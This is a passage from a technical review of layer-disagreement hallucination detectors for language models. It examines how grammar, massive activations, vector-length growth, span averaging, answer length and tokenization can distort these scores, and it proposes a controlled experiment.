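gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

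On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response. When the models had to recall catalogue numbers for software weaknesses and methods of attack, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004.

The recall result is limited evidence because the baseline left almost no room for improvement. Using only the identity of the catalogue number, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, and the same numbers could appear in both the training and the test data. A real number also counted as correct even if it belonged to a different weakness. The multiple-choice result is more informative, and there the hidden states improved modestly on the baseline.

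*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct only slightly, by at most 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The researchers' explanation is that the model itself decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must contain that decision, whereas an answer's correctness depends on the world and need not be represented anywhere in the network.

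Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue the opposite, that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and used the resulting direction to score new answers. On science questions with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.58 for the answer's probability. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, a direction fitted to that benchmark picked the right answer 38 to 52 percentage points more often than probability did, across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. But probability was the only output score in the comparison, and it picked the right answer on TruthfulQA only 29 to 40 per cent of the time. When a direction fitted to science questions was used to choose among a model's freely written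 answers, accuracy was 35.3 per cent, slightly below the 36.0 per cent for the model's usual answer. The researchers attribute this to the different format of the answers.

Part of the dispute comes from comparing results on two different tasks. A detector that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions can do well by recognising hard questions, which it can often identify from the prompt and the output. Difficulty doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results on both tasks for models that pass text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions to a baseline that included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The answer-selection results of Orgad and colleagues are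 therefore compatible with the small gains that Li and colleagues found.

Probe results also depend on the task. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote ordinary answers. It also describes a puzzle in which a model had to judge whether an ant would end up at a given point on a grid. The wording of the candidate answer gave no clue to whether it was right. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can therefore contain information about the answer that the output doesn't show, but only if the network has done part of the computation.

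The real conflict is over confident errors about familiar subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, a probe on LLaMA's last-token state scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations, while the answer's probability scored 0.49, so the hidden state contained information that this one output score lacked. That information might be a trace of the truth, or the probe might have learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, such as a country's largest city given as its capital. None of these studies tested a combined output baseline on associated hallucinations alone, which would help decide between these explanations.

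Even if the hidden state contains a trace of the truth, CoCoA might not detect it. A probe is trained on labelled answers to find which directions in the hidden state matter, whereas ConMLDS measures only how far the state turns between layers. ConMLDS could not distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra" if they turned the state equally far in different directions, though a probe could.

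## How grammar can raise disagreement without any factual error

ConMLDS and fMLDS measure how far a hidden state turns, regardless of the cause. The attribution premise is that the cause is mostly recall or its failure. Grammar is an obvious alternative. To continue a sentence, a network has to match nouns with verbs, which it does by adding vectors to the same residual stream that carries facts.

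### Where grammar appears in the layers

The early evidence comes from BERT, the model that fills in blanks. Hewitt and Manning (2019) searched its hidden states for dependency trees, which link every word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Canberra became the capital", "the" stands next to "became" but is two links away from it, because "the" belongs to "capital". Their structural probe learns a matrix B for each layer, so that

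|B(h(u) − h(v))|² ≈ the number of links between words u and v

where h(u) and h(v) are the hidden states of the two words. According to *Derivational Probing* (2025), the method revealed full syntactic trees in models such as BERT. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, cite a review that places these trees in BERT's middle layers and features of individual words in its early ones.

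According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that information about syntax appeared earlier in BERT than information about meaning. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) reports a similar order in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The researchers gave RoBERTa sentences with different kinds of anomalies and measured how surprising the hidden states were at each layer. Grammatical errors stood out from layers 3 and 4, and odd meanings only from layer 9. Violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. This is a bad sign for detectors that rely on untrained layer measurements, although the test compared sentences at the same layer and RoBERTa does not generate text from left to right.

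Grammar isn't confined to the middle layers in recent generative models either. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split Llama-3-8B's hidden states into features, and trained classifiers to recognise 17 word classes, such as nouns and determiners, from those features. Their main analysis covers layer 30, but the classifiers did about equally well at other depths, with a slight dip in the last few layers. With a small set of selected features, the average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.77 at layer 2, 0.79 at layer 15 and 0.81 at layer 30.

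A classifier named a word's class correctly 88 per cent of the time from the input vectors alone, before any layer had added anything, and 92 per cent of the time at layer 30. The scores are this close partly because a word's class is often clear from the word itself. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, avoided this problem by studying only words that occur in both of two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. In six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the part of the hidden state that reflected the word's class grew with depth. The layers therefore do add grammatical information to words whose role depends on the sentence, and grammar is most likely to change the vector's direction for those words.

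Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, examined whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model far larger than most in this research. They paired sentences that share a sequence of word classes but not a meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". On a scale where 0 means unrelated, the similarity between such pairs was above 0.7 at every layer when they kept the token vectors in order. It was still above 0.4 when they averaged the vectors, as CoCoA does. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and highest in the central ones. Averaging therefore weakens the grammatical signal without removing it, and the middle layers also encode a lot about meaning, which is different from recalling a fact.

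The way a sentence is built also changes the distances between its words in a model's representations. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 generative models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using dependency trees from a collection of English web text. They then compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In each, the eater is one link from the verb in the dependency tree. Yet in all 13 models, and at most layers, the probe put the two words closer together in the "think" version than in the "see" version, and further apart in the "expect" version. These shifts were typically 5 to 20 per cent of the usual distance.

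This evidence shows that the layers CoCoA scores encode grammar, but it doesn't measure how that encoding changes from one layer to the next. A grammatical feature that stays the same from layer 10 to layer 21 would lower ConMLDS, because it makes neighbouring vectors more alike. Grammar raises the score only if the layers add or revise grammatical information.

### From an ambiguous clause to a false positive

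Consider two versions of a true statement, made up here as an illustration:

- After Parliament moved, Canberra was the seat of government.
- After Parliament moved Canberra was the seat of government.

Australia's Parliament moved to Canberra from Melbourne in 1927, so both are correct. Without the comma, a reader may at first take Canberra to be the thing that Parliament moved, and has to start again at "was". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. In a language model, it could lead to a false positive as follows:

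1. At "Canberra", the network has read only "After Parliament moved Canberra". Its layers build up, at least in part, the reading in which Canberra is the object of "moved".
2. The next token, "was", rules that reading out. The states at "Canberra" come earlier and can't change, so any revision has to happen at "was" or after it.
3. At "was", attention brings in the outdated reading from "Canberra". Some layers then add vectors that correct it and make Canberra the subject of "was".
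4. These additions turn the hidden state, which increases the cosine distance between neighbouring layers.
5. The disagreement score passes the threshold, and the program flags a true sentence.

In an invented example, the state at "was" points at 0, 10 and 20 degrees in three middle layers when the sentence has the comma, and at 0, 40 and 20 degrees when it doesn't. ConMLDS is 0.010 with the comma and 0.098 without it, nearly ten times as high, although the state ends in the same direction in both versions. If the state in the final layer also points at 20 degrees, fMLDS rises only from 0.025 to 0.040. Averaging over the other tokens in the span would probably shrink the difference.

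Good evidence supports steps 1 and 2. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) studied garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. After reading one, the models were more likely to treat the noun in a new sentence as an object, for instance "the baby" in "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer was the object. When Ding replaced the garden-path sentence's hidden states at "the deer" with states from a different version of the sentence, almost all of the effect disappeared in the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models. The abandoned reading therefore stays in the context even though the states after "ran" encode the corrected one.

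Some models form the wrong reading even when the grammar excludes it. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer can't be the object of "hunted", although the words "hunted the deer" appear together. This sentence had little effect on later text in most models, but its effect was 45 per cent as large as the true garden path's in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half as large in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Grammatical confusion could therefore affect sentences that are not strictly ambiguous.

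The evidence for step 3 comes from a very small model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) traced the features that Pythia-70m uses to process garden-path sentences. Most features in early layers detected particular words, while many in late layers encoded syntax. Grammatical analysis seems to build up with depth, but the study did not measure how much it changes the hidden state's direction.

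Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022) come closest to measuring this in *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*. They collected 83 garden-path sentences and gave each to GPT-2 twice, once unchanged and once with a word or comma added to remove the ambiguity. They then compared the two hidden states at each matching word, using cosine similarity and Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries. As a control, they made the same addition to sentences that were already unambiguous. On average, the addition changed the hidden states more in the garden-path sentences.

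One of their examples begins "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape", where "walked" means "who was walked". Just before "tried", the hidden states of the two versions were nearly at right angles. They also moved apart at "cave", because the next word, "lit", could have been the main verb, as in "lit the torches". The word "by" resolves this ambiguity immediately, and most readers never notice it. The usual measure, how improbable each word is under the model, did not detect it. Ordinary sentences contain many such ambiguities, so a false positive may not require a missing comma or strange prose. Full garden paths also occur outside experiments, since Ding found that language models write them unprompted.

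Jurayj and colleagues show that hidden states reflect grammatical ambiguity, and that this ambiguity can greatly affect cosine similarity. But they compared two sentences rather than two layers. The two sentences' states at "cave" could turn by the same amount from layer to layer but in different directions. The states would then end up far apart, yet ConMLDS would be the same for both sentences. The researchers also subtracted the mean from the vectors before taking cosines, which CoCoA does not do, and they suggest that a few extreme coordinates made the cosines erratic. They leave the comparison of layers to future work, so steps 4 and 5 are plausible but untested.

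### What extra false positives cost

Even a modest rise in the false positive rate makes a detector much less useful, because correct spans usually far outnumber hallucinated ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 spans contain a hallucination and a detector catches 70 of those 100. The table shows the effect of doubling its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Hallucinations flagged | Correct spans flagged | Share of flags that are right |
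|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 20% | 70 | 180 | 28% |

A small group of grammatically complex sentences could cause the whole increase. If a fifth of the correct spans (180 of the 900) have complex grammar and the detector flags 60 per cent of them, it produces 108 false positives. The other 720 correct spans, flagged at the original rate of 10 per cent, add 72, for a total of 180. If hallucinations are equally common in complex and simple spans, and equally easy to catch, then only 14 of the 122 flags on complex spans mark actual hallucinations. That is about 11 per cent, compared with 44 per cent on simple spans. For a user who reads mostly legal or academic prose, the detector would perform much worse than its overall figures.

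Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives, but the detector would miss more hallucinations, particularly in plainly worded text, where grammar adds nothing to the score.

Grammatical differences between languages can also mislead hallucination detectors that don't use layer disagreement. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one such detector for translations from Sinhala to English. English often requires a subject or an auxiliary verb that colloquial Sinhala leaves out, so a correct translation has to add it. The detector can flag the addition as a hallucination because its training penalised words with no counterpart in the source. It flagged 129 sentences by one translation model, of which 36 also scored badly on a separate measure of meaning. Without human checks, nobody knows how many of the other 93 were false positives.

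### Ways to separate grammar from recall

CoCoA partly avoids this problem because it compares candidate continuations of the same text instead of applying a fixed threshold. If the text so far is convoluted, it affects every candidate's score, so much of the effect should cancel. This works best when the candidates have the same grammar, as "Canberra" and "Sydney" do after "The capital of Australia is". But CoCoA lets candidates vary in length and wording, so one might state a fact in a simple clause while another puts the same fact in a relative clause. The comparison does not correct for these differences, and the main experiments by Subbalakshmi and colleagues do not control for them.

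A shared opening can also affect candidates differently. Ding compared "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods". "They" can't be an object, so it is harder to misread as what the man hunted. In all 22 models that Ding tested on this point, "the deer" left a stronger trace of that misreading than "they" did, after allowing for differences between verbs. If two candidates shared the opening "While the man hunted" but continued in these different ways, the effects of grammar on their scores might not cancel.

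Another option is to score only the tokens that state the answer, as Badash and colleagues do in one version of their detector. For the garden-path sentence about Parliament, that means scoring "Canberra" and leaving out "was", where the revision would happen. This should remove a good deal of grammatical noise. But the grammatical role of "Canberra" is still unresolved when the network processes it, and the token's hidden state reflects that ambiguity too. The program must also find the answer, which is easy in a one-word reply and harder in a paragraph that makes several claims.

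A program could also subtract the typical score for each word class, since a name may normally cause more disagreement than "the". If "Canberra" scores 0.12 when names average 0.11, and "the" scores 0.08 when determiners average 0.03, then "Canberra" looks more suspicious by raw score, but "the" is further above its class average. Two findings give reason to expect such differences between classes. *DoLa* reports that predictions for names change in late layers, and *SH2* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across 1,000 documents, nouns, names and adjectives were harder for LLaMA2-7B to predict than determiners, conjunctions and prepositions. However, the *SH2* result concerns probability, and nobody has shown that disagreement scores follow the same pattern.

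Subtracting an average for each word class would not remove most of the problem, because the classes are too coarse. Houghton and colleagues found that word class, noun or verb, accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in hidden states. A further 2 to 8 per cent was specific to a particular word in a particular class, such as "walk" as a verb, and a single average for all verbs would miss it. Most of the rest depended on the word itself or its context. These figures describe hidden states, not disagreement scores, but the garden-path example has the same difficulty. "Canberra" is a name with or without the comma, so the program would subtract the same amount from both versions and the difference between them would remain.

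A more ambitious remedy is to remove grammar from the hidden state before measuring anything. To do this, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same sequence of word classes. The result, s, mostly reflects the shared grammar, because the meanings differ and tend to average out. They then removed from each sentence vector x the part that points along s:

x′ = x − [(x · s) / (s · s)] × s

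With x = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). After the subtraction, a classifier's accuracy at naming the word-class sequence fell from 85 to 10 per cent. Removing grammar did no harm to meaning on a second test, in which the researchers used cosine similarity to find each sentence's paraphrase among all the others. The right one was in the top three 90 per cent of the time, up from 85 per cent before the subtraction.

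The subtraction did less well in their other test, which checked whether sentences had the same nearest neighbours as their paraphrases. It reduced this similarity, most of all in the central layers, so it may remove some meaning from the layers that CoCoA scores. The method also needs many example sentences for each grammatical pattern, and the researchers' sentences had at most ten words. Because the direction s differs from layer to layer, subtracting it could itself raise a disagreement score by adding to the difference between neighbouring layers.

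A researcher could replace the fixed formula with a trained probe, which could in principle learn to ignore grammar but can also learn the wording of its training examples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted a direction for honesty to TruthfulQA questions, in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The direction reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.53 to 0.59 on 106 held-out questions whose sentence structure had been changed. Swapping in synonyms lowered the AUROC by about as much, so the weakness concerns wording in general and not only grammar. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) cites earlier probes that similarly failed on negated versions of their own training statements. A probe trained on varied wordings might do better, but it would need labelled answers,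 which CoCoA was designed to do without.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the attribution premise would vary truth and grammar separately, in pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | After Parliament moved, Canberra was the seat of government. | After Parliament moved Canberra was the seat of government. |
| **False** | After Parliament moved, Sydney was the seat of government. | After Parliament moved Sydney was the seat of government. |

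Researchers would run many such sets of four through a model and compute ConMLDS and fMLDS for each sentence. The effect of falsehood is the average score in the bottom row minus the average in the top row. The effect of grammar is the average in the right-hand column minus the average in the left. The premise holds only if the effect of falsehood is clearly larger than the effect of grammar.

Several other differences could distort the result. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are not equally famous, so each name should be the right answer in some sets and the wrong one in others. The comma is itself a token and may change the score without affecting the grammar. Ding's experiments suggest a way to remove its effect, by adding versions with a verb that can't take an object, such as "arrived":

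effect of ambiguity = (moved, no comma − arrived, no comma) − (moved, comma − arrived, comma)

Each term is the average score of one version. The subtraction cancels the general effects of leaving out a comma and of changing the verb, and leaves the effect that arises only when a missing comma makes an object reading possible.

The researchers would also have to ask about each fact in both wordings and keep only the facts that the model gets right both times. Difficult or unfamiliar phrasing can cause real errors, and then a high score would be a correct warning. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions cut the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some paraphrases turned a wrong answer into a right one. Kim and colleagues separate errors that disappear under an equivalent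 phrasing from errors that recur whatever the phrasing.

If simple true sentences scored 0.10, simple false ones 0.13, complex true ones 0.15 and complex false ones 0.18, falsehood would add 0.03 to the score and complex grammar would add 0.05. The score would perfectly separate true from false sentences of the same complexity. But any threshold low enough to flag the simple false sentences would also flag the complex true ones. An evaluation with equal numbers of all four kinds would produce an AUROC of 0.75, and that figure alone would not show that grammar had lowered it.

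No one appears to have published this experiment. The closest work is the rewording test on TruthfulQA, which changed the questions' structure but measured a trained direction at a single point, not disagreement between layers.

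## Distortions from vector geometry, averaging and text length

A disagreement score can change for reasons unrelated to facts or grammar, including the geometry of the network's vectors, the number of tokens averaged and the length of the answer. Some of these effects add random noise, which makes true and false answers harder to tell apart. Others add a systematic bias, which can create a difference between true and false answers or reverse an existing one.

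### A few very large coordinates

Suppose a token's hidden state is (100, 1, 0) after one layer and (100, 0, 1) after the next. The cosine similarity between the two states is 0 if only the last two coordinates are compared. With the first coordinate included, it is 0.9999, so the two layers appear to agree almost perfectly.

Real hidden states contain coordinates like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive value as one above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. For a short text, at most four of a layer's roughly 40,000 values were massive. They appeared at layer 2, always in the same two coordinates, and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Newer models have them too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values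 above 65,536 in Gemma-3, which are too large for a common 16-bit number format.

Most answer tokens have no massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations occur only at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break, which will often be in the prompt. In Mistral-7B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of", which a CoCoA span can easily include. One such token can dominate the average for the whole span. If its values were as large as LLaMA2-7B's, a ten-token average would have two coordinates of about 260 and 150, while the remaining coordinates together would have a length of very roughly 20. If the part of the vector formed by those remaining coordinates turned by a right angle, the cosine distance would be only about 0.004.

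This biases ConMLDS towards low disagreement. Massive activations shrink in the last few layers, however, which biases fMLDS towards high disagreement. If (100, 1, 0) in a middle layer becomes (0, 1, 0) in the final one, the cosine distance is 0.99, even though only the first coordinate has changed. A comma in one candidate answer could therefore lower that answer's disagreement under ConMLDS and raise it under fMLDS.

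Some coordinates are less extreme but large at most tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine between two vectors, u and v:

contribution of coordinate i = u(i) × v(i) / (|u| |v|)

They applied this to random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four older models. In layers 4 to 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 67 to 74 per cent of the average cosine. Yet setting the coordinates that dominate the cosine in GPT-2's last layer to zero hardly changed its predictions. The experiment compared different tokens at the same layer. But the same coordinates tended to be large from layer to layer, so they should also affect comparisons between neighbouring layers.

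A large shared coordinate also changes what the cosine measures. If two hidden states have the same large value, C, in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates are a and b, then

cosine distance ≈ |a − b|² / (2C²)

When one shared coordinate dominates, cosine distance depends on how far the vector moves in the other coordinates, rather than on how much it turns in them. In an earlier example, a correct answer's vector moved from (4, 0) to (4, 2) and a wrong answer's from (1, 0) to (1, 1), giving cosine distances of 0.11 and 0.29. Adding a shared coordinate of 100 to all four vectors changes the distances to 0.00020 and 0.00005, so the correct answer now looks less steady than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers often take longer steps but smaller turns, so a dominant coordinate could reverse CoCoA's ranking in practice.

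The size of this effect should vary between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A researcher could check any model by calculating how much each coordinate contributes to ConMLDS.

The usual correction is to standardise each coordinate. A program runs the model on ordinary text, records the coordinate's mean and standard deviation at each layer, and replaces each value x with

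z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

If the first coordinate in the opening example averages 100, the others average 0 and all have a standard deviation of 1, standardizing each coordinate turns the two states into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Standardizing needs no labelled answers and changes only the saved copy of the hidden states. Sun and colleagues found that setting four massive activations to zero inside LLaMA2-7B ruined its performance, but dropping them from a measurement does not affect the model.

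Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought cosine similarity closer to human ratings of how similar two words are, in every layer they tested except BERT's early ones. It worked more consistently than removing the directions in which the vectors varied most. Nobody appears to have tested whether it helps layer disagreement detect hallucinations. Standardising also gives equal weight to coordinates that barely affect the output. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that a layer can make large changes in such coordinates without affecting the prediction. Across three models and ten tasks, cosine similarity gave a wrong estimate of a layer's importance to performance in 93.8 per cent of cases, although it was somewhat correlated with that importance.

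### Attention sinks and compressed middle layers

Massive activations also affect how the middle layers work. Many attention heads put most of their weight on a token that carries little meaning, usually the first one, called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) linked these sinks to a second pattern, in which the tokens' hidden states seem to collapse onto very few directions in the middle layers.

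The researchers measured this compression by calculating the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lay along each of a set of perpendicular directions, then taking the entropy of those shares. Low entropy means that a few directions account for nearly all of the squared length. On 7,500 school maths problems, they compared the entropy with the length of the first token's vector in six models of up to about 8 billion parameters. When that vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers, entropy fell below 0.5 and nearly all attention heads began to use the first token as a sink. Changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

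An intervention on LLaMA3-8B showed that the massive activation caused both the fall in entropy and the attention sink. When researchers removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads using the sink fell from at least 85 per cent to zero.

The compression measure includes the first token, whose vector can be long enough to produce compression by itself, whether or not the middle layers agree with one another. If the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 10, a single direction holds at least 99 per cent of the squared length, wherever the other vectors point. The low entropy therefore gives almost no information about the answer's tokens.

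Attention sinks are more likely to affect those tokens. A head that attends to the first token copies almost nothing from it, so the head adds little to the hidden state at the answer. This should lower ConMLDS for both true and false answers, a bias that cancels when a program compares answers from the same model. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of the sinks in the middle layers varied with the prompt. This variation would add noise to a detector that applies one threshold to all questions. It should matter less for CoCoA, which compares candidates that follow the same prompt. Subtracting the typical score for similar prompts might help a threshold detector, but no published work has tested this.

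### Hidden states that grow with depth

Each layer adds a vector, f, to the hidden state, h, and the squared length of the sum is

|h + f|² = |h|² + 2(h · f) + |f|²

The state therefore gets longer unless f points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason hidden states tend to grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth factors of 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3 in the small GPT-2 and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B across the layers it analysed.

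Growth in the length of the states has opposite effects on Euclidean and cosine distance. When a state is 4.4 times as long, an addition must also be 4.4 times as long to turn it by the same angle, which raises the Euclidean distance. If the addition stays the same length, the cosine distance for small turns falls by a factor of about 19, the square of 4.4. With Gemma's growth, it would fall by a factor of only about 2.3. Euclidean scores therefore tend to give more weight to the upper layers, and cosine scores to the lower ones. The drift score of Ding and colleagues is Euclidean and covers the whole stack, so it probably reflects change near the top, whereas ConMLDS probably reflects change near the bottom of the middle third. This could be one reason the two scores point in opposite directions.

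For fMLDS, growth in vector length makes scores hard to compare across models. Suppose later layers stretch a middle state to 4.4 times its original length by adding vectors at right angles to it. Its cosine distance from the final state is then 0.77. If they stretch it to only 1.5 times its original length, the distance is 0.33. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore be useless for another. Some newer designs listed in *LayerRoPE* (2026) limit the growth by changing how layers combine their outputs, so the bias also depends on the architecture.

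Within one model, the growth affects true and false answers equally unless their hidden states differ in length. Cheang and colleagues found a 5 per cent difference at the subject of the question. With hidden states that far apart in length, the same addition would produce a cosine distance about 11 per cent larger for the shorter ones, with no extra instability in what the layers add.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives a reason to prefer cosine distance. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so the direction of the hidden state affects the next computation far more than its length does. But cosine distance still gives less weight to changes in late layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between neighbouring layers near the end of the network, so the distances there are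 below 0.05.

Dividing each layer's distance by its average on ordinary text would correct for this. If two steps normally score 0.10 and 0.02, and an answer scores 0.11 and 0.04, the adjusted values are 1.1 and 2.0. The unusual change in the later step stands out after the adjustment but adds only 0.02 to the raw total. Standardising the coordinates separately at each layer should have a similar effect. Neither correction seems to have been tried on a layer disagreement score.

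### Averaging over a span

A hallucination may be a single wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence. Subbalakshmi and colleagues average over tokens, which can then hide a large change at the name. Suppose that every token's state is (1, 0) at one layer, and that only the name's state changes at the next, to (0, 1). The table compares CoCoA's method with measuring each token's distance between the two layers and then averaging the distances.

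| Tokens in the span | Distance between averaged states | Average of the tokens' distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Averaging the distances over a ten-token span reduces the signal to a tenth, but averaging the states reduces it to less than a hundredth. Real hidden states don't all point the same way, so the exact figures will differ. Averaging the states can also make changes at different tokens cancel out, which should make long spans look even steadier.

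The penalty systematically favours longer spans, and CoCoA's candidates can vary in length. A wrong name followed by eight ordinary words could get a smaller penalty than the same name followed by two. The decoder's other term, the log probability of the span, normally falls as tokens are added, which favours shorter spans. Which effect is larger depends on the weight given to the penalty.

One remedy is to use the largest value in the span instead of the average. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two in trained classifiers that were otherwise alike. Taking the maximum of each feature did better in all twelve combinations of model and question-answering dataset, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on a scale of 100. On long answers, it raised the AUROC from 75.9 to 78.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model but made no difference for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Robust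 Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) similarly trains a detector on the few tokens that look most suspicious, on the assumption that only a few carry the signal.

These classifiers learn which features matter, so the gains may not carry over to a fixed formula like ConMLDS. Taking the maximum also introduces a length bias, in the opposite direction. If each correct token has a 1 per cent chance of an unusually high score, a ten-token answer has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 100-token answer about 63 per cent. Comparing spans of equal length avoids both biases.

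### Answer length as a rival explanation

Length matters even more if false answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of factual questions, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the AUROC of several scores, averaged over the three sets. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ, and effective rank estimates how many directions an answer's hidden states occupy.

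| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Effective rank | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Counting tokens worked about as well as effective rank at detecting hallucinations. EigenScore and effective rank, both based on hidden states, also rose with length, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 for EigenScore and 0.76 and 0.80 for effective rank. Much of their apparent success could therefore come from detecting long answers. But part of the length effect may come from how the researchers labelled the data, since they counted refusals as hallucinations and a polite refusal is often longer than a one-word answer.

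The study didn't measure layer disagreement, so it doesn't show how far length explains CoCoA's scores. If false answers are longer and averaging makes long answers look steadier, length would hide real instability, and ConMLDS might rank answers in reverse. A score that adds up disagreement over tokens without averaging would instead rise with length, so it would appear to detect hallucinations even if every token had the same score.

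Length can't explain every detector's performance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate rose from 27 per cent in the shortest fifth of responses to 85 per cent in the longest. Within each fifth, length alone predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, and the uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a trained detector using a model's internal states kept an AUROC of at least 0.955 in all four length groups. Its AUROC fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 examples.

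Researchers can control for length by matching true and false answers on it. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, did this for four models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters, which answered questions from supplied passages. After matching, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, close to chance, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model, still reached 0.81 to 0.91.

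The false answers in that test were correct answers with a detail deliberately changed, so they are easier to detect than natural errors. On 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth, perplexity scored only 0.58 on average. Matching on length leaves other shortcuts in the data, such as answer text leaking into the test prompt.

### How words are split into tokens

The same text can produce different hidden states when a tokenizer splits it differently. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) tested this in *TOKDRIFT* on code, where extra spaces often leave the meaning unchanged. For example, ".factorial" becomes the tokens ".factor" and "ial", but adding a space after the full stop produces "." and " factorial". The researchers made many such changes and compared the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model before and after, at the last token of each altered piece.

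The cosine similarity between the two states was almost 0 at the input. For most kinds of change, it rose and levelled off in the middle layers, then dropped at the last layer. If two states start at right angles and are 20 degrees apart by the middle layers, their turns up to that point must add up to at least 70 degrees. This turning happens while the network combines word pieces, and it has no obvious connection with the truth of an answer.

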